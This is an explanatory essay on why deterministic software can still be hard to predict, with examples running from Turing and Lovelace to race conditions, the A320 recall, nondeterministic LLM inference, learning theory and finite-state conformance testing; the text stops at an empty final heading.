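# Why deterministic programs are hard to predict, and how far built-in constraints can be relied on

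## What determinism promises and what it leaves open

A computer program is a list of instructions for changing stored values. It is deterministic when its current state and input fully determine its next state. Two runs that start in the same state and receive the same input therefore go through the same steps and produce the same output. Deterministic programs are the most familiar kind of software, and much engineering depends on them.

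Yet the people who write and run deterministic programs often cannot tell what a program will do until they run it. This matters most when a system has a built-in rule that is supposed to hold in all circumstances, such as a limit on the dose a medical machine delivers. Knowing that the program is deterministic is not enough to tell whether the rule will hold.

### State, input and a single step

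The instruction x := x + 1 tells a machine to take the number it has stored under the name x, add one, and store the result under the same name. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, use it to work out what determinism requires. If x holds the value A before the instruction runs, it holds A + 1 afterwards. Computer scientists write this as

{x = A} x := x + 1 {x = A + 1}

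with the condition before the step in the left-hand braces and the condition after it in the right-hand ones. The notation leaves out a further condition that Ladkin and colleagues call crucial: every other stored value must stay as it was. If the instruction might also alter some y, in a way nobody has specified, then knowing the memory beforehand no longer tells anyone what the memory will be afterwards.

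The state of a program is everything it has stored at a given moment. If a program stores only x = 4 and y = 9, an instruction that adds 1 to x always leads to the state x = 5, y = 9. Input can be treated as another stored value that arrives from outside during the run. If every instruction has only one possible result from a given state and input, the starting state and the sequence of inputs determine every later state. This is true even of programs that never stop, whose state at any moment depends only on the starting state and the inputs received by then.

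All of this describes the program as its language defines it, but a faulty processor can get even a fully specified step wrong. *Determinism*, an article in *ACM Transactions on Embedded Computing Systems*, argues that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems, and that whether a model has it depends on how one defines its inputs and behaviour. For example, a program that prints the time of day is deterministic if the clock reading counts as an input, but otherwise it is not, because each run gives a different output from what looks like the same starting point.

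### Fixed, repeatable and foretold

Anyone who says that a program holds no surprises because it is deterministic is conflating three claims: that the state and input determine the output, that a second run will reproduce it, and that a person can predict it.

People may fail to reproduce a deterministic program's output because they must restore its whole state and supply every input again, including those they didn't recognize as inputs. If a database the program uses has gained one entry since yesterday, today's run starts from a different state and may produce a different output. Ladkin and colleagues observe that in practice people can rarely be certain that nothing in a system or its surroundings has changed.

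A program's output can be repeatable and still be hard to predict. A pseudo-random number generator turns a starting number into numbers that look random. The same starting number always produces the same result, which lets engineers test software that uses the generator. In principle, a person could work out the result by hand, but designers aim to make any such calculation far slower than the generator itself. For some generators, it would take more computing power than anyone can reasonably obtain. Someone with a copy of the generator can get the result in advance by running the copy, but only if they know the starting number.

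A program is predictable for a given person when that person can correctly forecast its behaviour before it runs, using the information and computing time they have. Whether the program is deterministic does not depend on anyone's information or computing time.

A short program that Ladkin and colleagues describe shows even more clearly that a deterministic program can be hard to predict. It sets x to 0.534, then replaces x with λ(1 − x²) − 1, where λ is a constant, a very large number of times. At the end, it sets y to 1 if x is below 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. The program is three lines long and its answer is a single digit, but for suitable values of λ the loop is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in x grow until they dominate the result. With λ = 2, a difference roughly doubles each round, so a change in the sixth decimal place affects the whole result after about twenty rounds. Computers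 also round their numbers, so a forecaster who worked out the true mathematical value of x could still be wrong about the y that the machine returns, even though the machine returns the same y each time.

This confusion also occurs outside computing. *Causal Determinism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes a tendency to confuse determinism with predictability and with fate.

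### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

Writers who hold that a computer cannot surprise its programmers usually quote Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she published a translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, and added long notes of her own. In *Notes by the Translator*, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything. It can do whatever we know ..."

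People often retell Lovelace's remark as saying that the engine can do *only* what we know how to order. She did not write "only", though the surrounding passage suggests that reading. Either way, she thought a person could give the orders without knowing the results. Her example is eliminating nine unknowns from a set of ten equations, which by her count takes 330 rounds of multiplying and subtracting, all governed by the same three instruction cards. She wrote that the person preparing the cards must know the series of operations but need never have worked out the answer. She thought much of the engine's value might lie in this. Astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients of the moon's motion by hand, and their figures agreed exactly for only 101.

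A century later, the mathematician Alan Turing answered a stronger version of the remark, that a machine can never take us by surprise. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied from experience: "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He said this happened because he did not calculate enough to know what to expect, or calculated in a hurry. He would assume, for example, that the voltage at one point was the same as at another, and forget the assumption by the time he ran the experiment.

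Turing thought that the view that machines cannot surprise us rests on a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone. They assume that as soon as a mind has a fact, it also has all the consequences of that fact. This assumption is often useful, but it is false. Anyone who has learnt to multiply has all the facts needed to decide whether a given forty-digit number is prime, but almost nobody could say offhand whether it is.

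How much work it takes to predict a deterministic machine depends on the machine. One of Turing's examples is a wheel that clicks round through three positions, with a lever that can stop it and a lamp that lights in one position. A small table covers everything the wheel can do. The Manchester computer of Turing's time had about 2^165,000 possible states, a number with some 50,000 digits. Turing held that a table of this kind makes it possible to predict what such a machine will do. He was right in principle, but nobody could write out the table for the Manchester computer.

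Turing also thought these machines easier to predict than the physical world, where moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. In a machine with distinct states, a switch that sits slightly off its "on" position still counts as on, and the disturbance goes no further. This argument covers only disturbances too small to change the state, so it doesn't help a forecaster who has the state itself slightly wrong. In the chaotic loop, a forecaster with one wrong digit in x is starting from a different state and will predict different values. Someone who sees only a program's replies has even less to go on, which is why Turing defied anyone to predict how a small program of his would answer untried numbers.

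In the BBC radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing (1951) said that a machine can do only what people actually order it to do, since anything else would be a mechanical fault. But this does not mean they know what their orders will lead to. The talk compares the programmer to someone who plants a seed, which comes up whether or not that person understands germination.

According to a Stanford Encyclopedia passage that Mind Matters (2020) reprints, Bringsjord and colleagues rejected this answer to Lovelace in 2001, arguing that Turing had given "surprise" a very superficial meaning. They agreed that computers do things we did not intend, because we are not clever or careful enough or because the hardware occasionally fails, but they argued that none of this amounts to originating anything. This seems a fair point about Lovelace, since she wrote about originating and not about surprise.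 But it makes little difference to forecasting, because a program that originates nothing can still surprise someone who has to predict what it will do.

### Doing what the program says

Turing distinguished two senses in which a machine can make a mistake. Errors of functioning occur when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from how it was designed to. Philosophers like to ignore these errors and discuss abstract machines, which are free of them by definition and in this sense never make mistakes. Errors of conclusion arise only when people attach a meaning to the output. A machine that types "0 = 1" may be following its instructions perfectly, but the statement is still false. Turing added that a machine that drew general conclusions from observations would sometimes make errors of conclusion even if its method were reasonable.

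Lovelace had already seen part of this. She wrote that even if the mechanism is unerring, "the cards may give it wrong orders". Determinism doesn't protect against this, because a machine free of errors of functioning will carry out a wrong order exactly as given, and will do so again whenever the same state and input recur.

The dispute has more recently extended to armed robots. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy's Office of Naval Research, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) call the belief that "robots will do only what we have programmed them to do" a "common misconception". They consider it sorely outdated because it dates from when one person could write and understand a whole program. Teams now write programs of millions of lines, no team member knows the whole program, and parts of it may interact in ways that nobody has tested. They conclude that no individual can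 predict the effect of a given command with absolute certainty. They add that even rules as simple as Asimov's Laws of Robotics can create unexpected dilemmas.

The evidence is good, but it counts against a different belief from the one they quote. "What we have programmed them to do" can mean either the instructions the programmers wrote or the behaviour they had in mind. A robot in working order does follow its instructions, however many people wrote them, as Turing granted in his talk. But when a program is large and written by a team, we can't assume that its instructions match what anybody had in mind. The same distinction applies to what Lin and colleagues call emergent behaviours, which they describe as arising from sheer complexity without anyone having programmed them. In a deterministic program, the code and the input still produce such behaviours, even though no line of the code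 describes them.

Their other argument is that designers cannot predict with reasonable certainty what a robot will learn from experience, because if they could, they would program it in directly. This goes too far, since one can be fairly sure that a well-trained chess program will beat a beginner without being able to predict any of its moves. Turing took the more moderate view that a learning machine's teacher will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, but may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. A machine that learns can also be deterministic, because the rules that govern how it learns can stay the same while what it has learnt becomes part of its state.

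### A rule in a valve controller

A built-in constraint is a rule that a system's makers put into it and intend to hold for every input. In a hypothetical example, a valve connects a pressurised tank to equipment that cannot withstand high pressure. Many times a second, a small deterministic program, the controller, reads the pressure and temperature and either opens the valve or keeps it shut. Its one built-in constraint is that it must never open the valve when the pressure is above a set limit.

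Each reading is a 32-bit number, which can take about 4.3 billion values. Two readings can form 2^64 possible pairs, or roughly 18 billion billion, before counting anything the program has stored from earlier readings. The rule has to hold for all of them, even though it may be a single line of code that looks obviously right.

The controller's state and readings determine its command, so an engineer who restores the same state and supplies the same readings should see the same command again. She cannot tell from this whether any of the 18 billion billion pairs of state and readings would make the controller open the valve at too high a pressure. If a memory chip flips a digit of the stored limit and the valve opens, Turing would have called that an error of functioning. If a programmer has typed "less than" instead of "greater than", the hardware is working perfectly, but "open" is the wrong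 answer to whether it is safe to open the valve.

Her forecast can fail because she lacks part of the state or input, or the computing time to work out what follows from what she has. It can also fail because the program contains a mistake, so the instructions she trusts don't do what the programmers intended, or because somebody has deliberately changed the program since she studied it.

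## Checking whether a program really repeats itself

Before an engineer can learn much from a program's past behaviour, she needs to know whether it behaves the same way twice. To find out, she lists everything that might affect the output, fixes each item at a recorded value, runs the program again and compares the two outputs bit for bit. If they differ, she looks for the first difference.

Listing the inputs is usually the hardest step. For the valve controller, the list begins with the pressure and temperature readings and whatever the program has stored from earlier ones. It should also include the clock, the version of the program, the compiler that translated it into machine instructions, and the processor. Anything that affects the output but is missing from the list is a hidden input, and a single one can make two apparently identical runs differ.

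Ladkin and colleagues give a partial list of conditions that software must meet before anyone can expect it to repeat itself. The hardware must have no intermittent faults. The system must keep no data between runs, which rules out databases. It must have no race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two tasks reaches a given point first. Every connected system must also be deterministic and keep no data, which rules out clocks. No outside event may interrupt a user's session at an unsynchronised moment, which rules out live communications.

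Almost no useful system passes this test if it is taken literally. The valve controller fails it if it stores earlier readings. But an engineer can handle a stored value or a clock reading by recording it and supplying it again on the second run. Races and hardware faults are harder to handle because an ordinary record of inputs doesn't capture them.

The comparison has to cover the stored bits, because displays round numbers. Two runs may both show a pressure of 5.00 when one has stored 4.9999 and the other 5.0001, and if the limit is 5, the rule forbids opening the valve in one run but not the other. To find where two long runs first differ, the engineer can save the whole state at intervals, compare the copies from the middle of each run, and keep halving the stretch that contains the first difference. If a difference persists once it has appeared, about twenty comparisons will locate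 where it began among a million saved states. But saving takes time, and the delay can change which of two competing tasks finishes first, so saving the states sometimes makes the difference disappear.

### Two tasks and one number

Suppose two tasks share a stored number, currently 100. One task adds 10 to it and the other doubles it. The result is 220 if the addition runs first and 210 if the doubling does. But each task reads the number, works out the new value and writes it back in separate steps. If both tasks read 100 before either writes, the later write overwrites the earlier one, and the result is 110 or 200.

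Every instruction in this example is deterministic. The hidden input is the order of the steps, which may depend on how busy the processor is or on a difference of a few microseconds in a disk's response. Programmers often add a lock, which makes one task wait until the other has finished all three steps. A lock prevents the results 110 and 200, but either task can still go first, so the result may still be 210 or 220. Ladkin and colleagues attribute the deaths of patients treated with the Therac-25 radiation machine to race conditions.

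In October 2025 a race condition disrupted Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computers to many other companies. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* dates the start of the trouble to 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October, in northern Virginia. It started in the software that maintains network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. A program called the Planner regularly produced new plans listing the addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently put the plans into effect. Before starting on a plan, each Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one already in force.

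That night one Enactor was unusually delayed and had to keep retrying. The Planner produced many newer plans in the meantime, and a faster Enactor applied one of them and began deleting plans that were much older. At the same moment, the delayed Enactor wrote its old plan over the new one, relying on a check that had been correct when it ran but was now out of date. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now in force, and every address for the service in that region disappeared. This left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped all the Enactors from applying further plans, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They restored the addresses by 2:25 am, but the resulting failures in other services lasted until the following afternoon. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race.

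The Enactors had a built-in constraint that an older plan must never replace a newer one. The code that checked this worked as written, but the constraint failed because time passed between the check and the action. AWS describes the interaction as unlikely, so anyone who had rerun an Enactor on the same plans would almost certainly have seen it succeed. The valve controller has the same weakness if another task can delay it between reading a safe pressure and opening the valve.

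### Choices that C leaves to the compiler

A program can also change its behaviour when nobody has edited it. Programmers write in a language such as C, and a compiler translates what they write into instructions for a particular processor. The C standard leaves the effect of some legitimate statements open. Ladkin and colleagues note that working out what such a statement does requires knowing which compiler will translate it.

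C does not fix which function in f() + g() runs first. If x starts at 1, f doubles x, g adds 1 to x, and each returns the new value of x, the sum depends on the order. If f runs first, f returns 2 and g returns 3, so the sum is 5. If g runs first, g returns 2 and f returns 4, so the sum is 6. Two compilers can therefore produce different results from the same program while both following the definition of the language.

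Other gaps matter more to someone relying on a built-in constraint. C places no requirement on what happens when a program adds 1 to the largest value an ordinary signed integer can hold. A compiler may therefore assume that this never happens and remove a test written to detect it, so the program that runs can lack a safety check that is still in its source code.

Teams that need high reliability often use only the part of C whose behavior the standard fully defines, or adopt a further document that defines the rest. To check whether a program repeats itself, an engineer should keep the compiled program and rerun it, since recompiling the source makes the compiler an input again. Some projects also ensure that anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file, a practice known as reproducible builds.

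### Faulty hardware and the A320 recall

Hardware can also keep a program from repeating itself, for instance when heat or humidity makes a processor malfunction occasionally. Radiation can do the same, and in November 2025 it led to one of the largest recalls in aviation.

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched nose-down without any command from the pilots. According to the French accident investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, this lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. BEA adds that it likely happened during a switchover involving the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help control pitch and roll. The US investigators' preliminary findings, reported in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, are that the aircraft lost about 100 feet in smooth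 air and 22 people had minor injuries.

On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that its analysis of a recent event suggested strong solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need. Kammel and Philip (2025) identified the event as the JetBlue flight. Regulators ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, but allowed a few flights without passengers to reach a workshop. By 1 December, fewer than 100 of around 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the change, according to Airbus (2025). In *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the US regulator, the FAA, estimated that the change would take three hours of labour per aircraft and warned that the fault could move the elevators, which control pitch, far enough to exceed the strength of the airframe.

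The recall was large, but the evidence that radiation caused this incident is inconclusive. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), from the European regulator EASA, calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. A news report, *Airbus says most of its recalled 6,000 A320 jets now modified*, called the link "possible but unproven". Such a cause is hard to prove by repetition because a particle can change one stored bit without damaging the program. An investigator who then replays the flight's readings on the ground will see the correct command.

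Radiation can strike any version of the computer, yet the recall covered only one, L104, and the first remedy was to install L103+. If radiation was the cause, the versions presumably differ in how well they detect or withstand corrupted data. Engineers can look for such errors in their own systems by running two machines on the same inputs and comparing the results, since both are unlikely to suffer the same error at the same moment.

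### The same prompt, different answers

Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, often give different answers to the same prompt even when the software makes no random choices. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. Above zero, the software uses pseudo-random numbers, which an engineer can repeat by fixing the starting number. At zero, it always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that the answer can still change depending on whether the server processes the prompt alone or together with others.

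The explanation starts with how computers add. They store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Take a machine that keeps three digits, and let a = 1000, b = 4 and c = 4. Then

(a + b) + c = 1000 + 4 = 1000

because a + b is 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 again gives 1004, which rounds the same way. But

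a + (b + c) = 1000 + 8 = 1010

because 1008 rounds to 1010. The true sum is 1008. Real machines keep more digits, but the order still matters. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, researchers at the AI company summed the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different totals.

Many people had blamed this rounding together with the way graphics processors (GPUs) work. These chips split a calculation across many cores, and if the cores add their results as they finish, the order of addition may vary from run to run. Thinking Machines Lab found this explanation incomplete. When its researchers multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. The calculations a model normally uses to produce text do not depend on which core finishes first.

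A server's answers depend on how many requests it handles at once. To save time, the server groups requests from different users into a batch. When the batch is large, each core can add up a whole sum by itself. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum into parts, give the parts to different cores and combine the results. This changes how the numbers are grouped, as in going from (a + b) + c to a + (b + c). *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) gives an example from real code in which the batch size determines the number of parts. The server would repeat its answers if given exactly the same set of requests, but each user's answers also depend on other users' requests, which that user cannot see.

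The resulting differences are tiny and usually change nothing. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can reverse their order, and the model then generates every later token from a different text. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

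A short check could easily have missed this split. If the runs were independent, someone who sent the prompt ten times and compared only the first 103 tokens would have seen complete agreement about 92% of the time.

The laboratory fixed this by making the order of addition the same for every batch size. In one part of the model, for example, the usual software might divide a sum over 1,000 stored items into four parts of 250, with the number of parts depending on how much else the GPU has to do. The new version always uses parts of 256, with a remainder of 232, so the boundaries stay in the same places. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the server ran more slowly. In a speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 sequences of roughly 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the repeatable version. A better routine for one step cut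 the 55 seconds to 42. The team behind SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted the approach, as described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead of SGLang's version at about 34%.

Because a batch runs as a whole, one request that needs a repeatable answer can slow down all the others in it. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured this on SGLang. A batch of eleven ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the eleven required repeatability, the rate for the whole batch fell to about 415.

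Their alternative lets the model generate tokens at full speed and checks them afterwards. After a few dozen tokens, the system recomputes them in a pass that always handles the same number of tokens, so it always adds in the same order. It keeps the tokens that match. At the first mismatch, it uses the token from the checking pass, discards everything after it and resumes from there. It also replaces the intermediate results stored by the fast pass, since small errors in those could affect later tokens. Users see only checked tokens. In the same eleven-request test, this system produced 911 tokens a second.

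The method works well because mismatches are rare. When Gond and colleagues ran requests alone and then in changing batches, the two versions typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, though they soon had almost nothing in common after the first difference. Even when every request had to be repeatable, the system recomputed at most 11% of tokens in any of eight workloads. It was faster than SGLang's repeatable mode in seven of them and 6% slower in the other. It helps most in services where only a few requests need to be repeatable. *CoRun* (2026) instead keeps most of the fast software and controls the size of the batch that each request runs in.

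Hidden inputs other than batching can also change a model's answers. Servers often save their work on the opening of a prompt in case another request begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that reusing this saved work can change answers even when the server handles every request alone. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that the type and number of GPUs and the precision of the stored numbers also matter. *Vosti* (2026) argues that repeatability has to hold across the whole serving system, because routines that always add in the same order cannot make answers repeatable if the rest of the system passes them different data. Someone who runs a model on her own machines can hold all of these conditions constant or record them, but a customer of a commercial service can usually only send the same prompt many times and count the different answers.

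### Replay and its limits

Repeatability is worth the effort when something has gone wrong. An investigator who has the recorded state and inputs can reproduce the failure, change one thing at a time until it stops, and then confirm that a repair works on the input that caused it. Without repeatability, the program may run correctly after the repair only because the timing was different. An auditor can also run the program on the recorded inputs to confirm that it produces the output its owner reported. Gond and colleagues say the main uses that need identical output from a language model are safety audits, evaluations and regression tests, which rerun old tests after a change.

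None of this shows what the program will do with an input it has not yet received. If the valve controller takes ten pairs of readings a second, and the engineer replays a 30-day record and every command matches, she has good evidence that the commands depend only on what she recorded. But the record contains about 26 million pairs, at most one in 700 billion of the possible pairs, and replaying it a thousand times adds no new ones. Likewise, 1,000 identical answers about Feynman don't show what the model will write if the prompt names a different physicist.

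## Predicting new outputs from outputs already seen

Suppose the engineer has confirmed that the valve controller responds the same way to the same readings, but its manufacturer will not show her the code. She can feed it readings and record whether it opens the valve. She wants to predict what it will do with readings she hasn't tried.

### Counting the possible answers

In the simplest case the controller stores nothing, so its command depends only on the current pair of readings. The pair takes up 64 bits, so a table with 2^64 entries, each either "open" or "shut", describes the controller's whole behaviour. Each observation fills in one entry, so at a million observations a second, filling the table would take about 585,000 years.

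She cannot justify stopping early by logic alone. There are 2^(2^64) ways to fill in such a table, and each new observation rules out half of those that remain. Exactly half of the remaining tables have "open" at any given untried entry and half have "shut", so each untried entry is as uncertain as it was at the start, however many others she has tried.

Philosophers call this the problem of induction. In 1955 Nelson Goodman observed that the green emeralds found so far support the claim that emeralds are green, but are equally compatible with the claim that they are green until some future date and blue afterwards. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) discusses the riddle using 1 January 2030 as the date. Nobody expects emeralds to change colour this way, but a programmer can make a program change its behaviour on a chosen date with one line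 of code, and trial versions of commercial software routinely do so.

### Narrowing the candidates

In practice the engineer knows something about how people build controllers. Suppose she is sure that this one compares the pressure with a fixed limit and ignores the temperature. Then only the limit is unknown, and it has about 4.3 billion possible values. She can test a pressure in the middle of the range, see whether the valve opens, and rule out half the possible limits. If she keeps halving the range this way, she will find the exact limit in about 32 tests. But if the controller ignores its limit at one particular temperature, those tests probably won't reveal it.

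Often she cannot choose the readings and has to learn from whatever arrives. The theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant began in 1984, covers this case. It assumes that the program is one of 2^K candidates and that the observations are independent random samples of the inputs the program will meet later. The observer picks any candidate that agrees with everything she has seen. She needs at most

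m = (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

observations, where ε is the share of future inputs she is willing to get wrong and δ is the risk she accepts of doing worse than that. With K = 1,000 and both ε and δ at 1%, m is about 69,800.

In the proof, a candidate is bad if it is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs. A bad candidate agrees with one random observation with probability below 1 − ε, and with all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most 2^K bad candidates, so the chance that at least one matches all m observations is at most 2^K × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula. In the example, a bad candidate has at most about one chance in 10^303 of matching all the observations. There are about 10^301 candidates, so the chance that at least one bad candidate matches them all is at most about 1%.

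Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, explain that δ cannot be zero because a random sample might, with very bad luck, consist of the same input over and over. Since a finite sample can always miss some rare input, ε cannot be zero either.

K is roughly the length of the program in bits, because there are 2^K strings of K bits. The number of observations needed therefore grows only in proportion to the program's length. For a one-megabyte program, K is 8 million, and the same accuracy requires about 555 million observations, which take nine minutes at a million a second. The reduction from 585,000 years to nine minutes comes entirely from assuming that the program is short.

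The theory also covers some infinite sets of candidates, such as rules with a limit that can be any real number. In place of K, it uses the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the candidates can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules that answer "yes" between two limits and "no" elsewhere have a VC dimension of 2, because no such rule can answer yes, no, yes to three inputs in ascending order. If the dimension is infinite, no finite number of observations is enough for some distributions of inputs, and the observer is in the same position as with the unrestricted table.

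The assumption that future inputs resemble past ones is the weak point for someone checking a built-in constraint. Aaronson considers it the theory's most serious drawback. Pressure hardly changes between readings, so the 26 million pairs in the valve controller's 30-day record amount to far fewer independent observations. The record may also contain no pressure above the limit. A candidate could then fit the record perfectly and still be wrong about every dangerous pressure, and it would count as accurate if such pressures are rare enough. Engineers who estimate failure rates from tests face the same difficulty.

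### Enough information, too much computation

The formula gives the number of observations that would be enough to settle on a good candidate, but not a way to find one. Turing's 1950 paper contains an early example of the difference. He was answering the argument that people cannot be machines because nobody can write down complete rules for their behaviour. Turing replied that if people could always find such rules by watching, someone should be able to find those of a deterministic machine within a reasonable time, "say a thousand years". He had set up a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the program's output for any number they had not tried.

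Elsewhere in the paper, Turing counts storage in binary digits. If his "units" were also binary digits, the program was one of at most 2^1000, and 69,800 replies to random numbers would have been enough to predict 99% of the rest. The computer could have produced that many in 39 hours. The observer would then have had to find a program that fitted them, and no computer could try 2^1000 candidates in a thousand years. There may have been a shortcut, since two or three replies would have been enough to recognize a program that merely added 7. Turing did not describe his program, so his challenge did not prove that its replies were unpredictable.

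*How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1986) opens with Turing's challenge and shows how to build programs that meet it, given one assumption. A black box that answers every 64-bit number with a truly random 64-bit number would need a table of about 10^21 bits. The paper's version needs only a short program and a 64-bit secret key. If the key is long enough, no feasible computation can tell the program's answers from random ones. A program with this property is called a pseudorandom function.

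The construction starts from a pseudo-random generator that turns k bits into 2k bits. To compute the output for an input, the program runs the generator on the key and looks at the first bit of the input. It keeps the left half of the generator's output if the bit is 0 and the right half if it is 1. It then runs the generator on that half, uses the second bit of the input to choose again, and so on through the last bit. A 64-bit input takes 64 runs, and each input produces a different sequence of choices.

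Goldreich and colleagues consider an observer who lacks only the function's secret key. She may ask for the outputs for inputs of her own choosing. She then picks a new input, receives two numbers, one the true output and the other random, and has to say which is which. She can do hardly better than chance, so she cannot reliably recognise the next output even when she sees it. This holds for any observer whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. The result depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, though modern cryptography relies on them.

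If pseudorandom functions exist, then some programs can't be learned in practice, purely because the computation would take too long, as Aaronson points out. For a function with a 128-bit key, the formula gives only about 9,300 observations as enough for 99% accuracy, but trying every key at a trillion a second would take about 10^19 years. A program can use such a function to choose which inputs to treat differently, which is one reason testing from outside may never reveal a backdoor.

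Much weaker generators can also produce numbers that look random. A linear congruential generator multiplies its stored number by a constant a, adds a constant c, and keeps the remainder after dividing by m. Goldreich and colleagues noted that an observer can easily compute its next number from the earlier ones, even without knowing the constants. Neural networks can learn to do this from examples. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) reports that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, succeeded with m up to 2^32.

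Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, studied permuted congruential generators, which use the same arithmetic but scramble the stored number and hide part of it before giving an output. They trained networks on sequences made with many values of a and c, then tested them on sequences made with new values. For the variant they studied most closely, accuracy passed 90% after the network had seen about half the square root of m outputs, which is 128 when m is 2^16 and 1,024 when m is 2^22, the largest value they tried. In a simpler variant that showed only one bit of each stored number, with m at 2^16, the network still predicted the 256th output correctly 95% of the time.

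NumPy, a widely used mathematical library for Python, uses a generator of this family with m = 2^128. If the same pattern continued that far, the network would need 2^63 outputs, which would take about 292,000 years to generate at a million per second. This is weak evidence that the generator is safe, because other attacks exploit its arithmetic directly when the attacker knows a and m.

### Hidden state and the combination lock

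When a program stores something between inputs, an observer has to consider sequences of inputs, which far outnumber single inputs. Edward Moore did foundational work on this problem in 1956 with gedanken-experiments, or thought experiments. In these, an experimenter can only supply inputs to a sealed machine with a finite number of states and watch its outputs.

One of Moore's examples was a combination lock. An electronic lock might have ten digit keys and a six-digit combination, with any wrong digit sending the user back to the start. It needs only seven states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far, from none to six. Until someone enters the last correct digit, it behaves like a box that never opens, so an observer may have to try all 10^6 combinations. With k symbols and n positions there are k^n combinations, so each further position adds one state and multiplies the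 number of combinations by k. A twenty-digit lock has 21 states and 10^20 combinations.

A fault in a machine can go unnoticed in the same way. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) uses the example of a turnstile with two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push on the bar lets someone through only when it is unlocked. A faulty copy could also open on the third push in a row without a coin, using two extra states to count the pushes. A tester who tried one coin and one push in each of the two expected states would find nothing wrong.

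In conformance testing, the tester looks for such faults using a specification, without being able to see inside the machine. For each combination of state and input in the specification, the tester resets the machine, enters the inputs that should lead to that state, and then enters the input to be checked. To confirm that the machine has moved to the right state, the tester then enters further inputs that produce different responses in different states.

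If the machine has no more states than the specification, and the reset works, this procedure catches every fault. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, say the test takes roughly pn³ inputs, where n is the number of states and p the number of different inputs, and that some specifications need a test this long. They credit the Soviet researcher Vasilevskii with the upper and lower bounds and Chow with an efficient method for constructing the test. But for almost all specifications, according to Yannakakis in *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, a test whose length grows only slightly faster than pn is enough.

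Each possible extra state multiplies the worst-case test length by p, the number of inputs, because the extra states could form a combination lock. For a machine with ten states and ten inputs, the test takes around 10,000 inputs if there are no extra states and around 10^14 if there may be ten. At a million inputs a second, the longer test would take about three years. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) treats the number of extra states as a measure of the tester's uncertainty about the machine. If the tester cannot set a limit on that number, no finite test is enough, because the machine might behave correctly throughout the longest test and go wrong on the next input.

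A tester rarely has good grounds for assuming a small limit on the number of extra states. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states, so one forgotten 32-bit counter can multiply it by about four billion. They suggest assuming instead that every state of the machine lies within a few inputs of some state the tester already knows how to reach. This allows for many more extra states, and they proved that two established methods of generating tests catch every fault in machines that satisfy the assumption. Three other well-known methods sometimes miss one. The assumption suits ordinary mistakes such as the turnstile's, which lies two pushes from a familiar state, but it doesn't help with a lock that has a long combination.

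Testers need far fewer inputs when they can read a program's state. Some communication systems allow this, and Lee and Yannakakis show that trying every input once in every state is then enough. If the six-digit lock displayed the number of correct digits so far, a thief would need at most 60 guesses instead of a million.

### Starting values known only approximately

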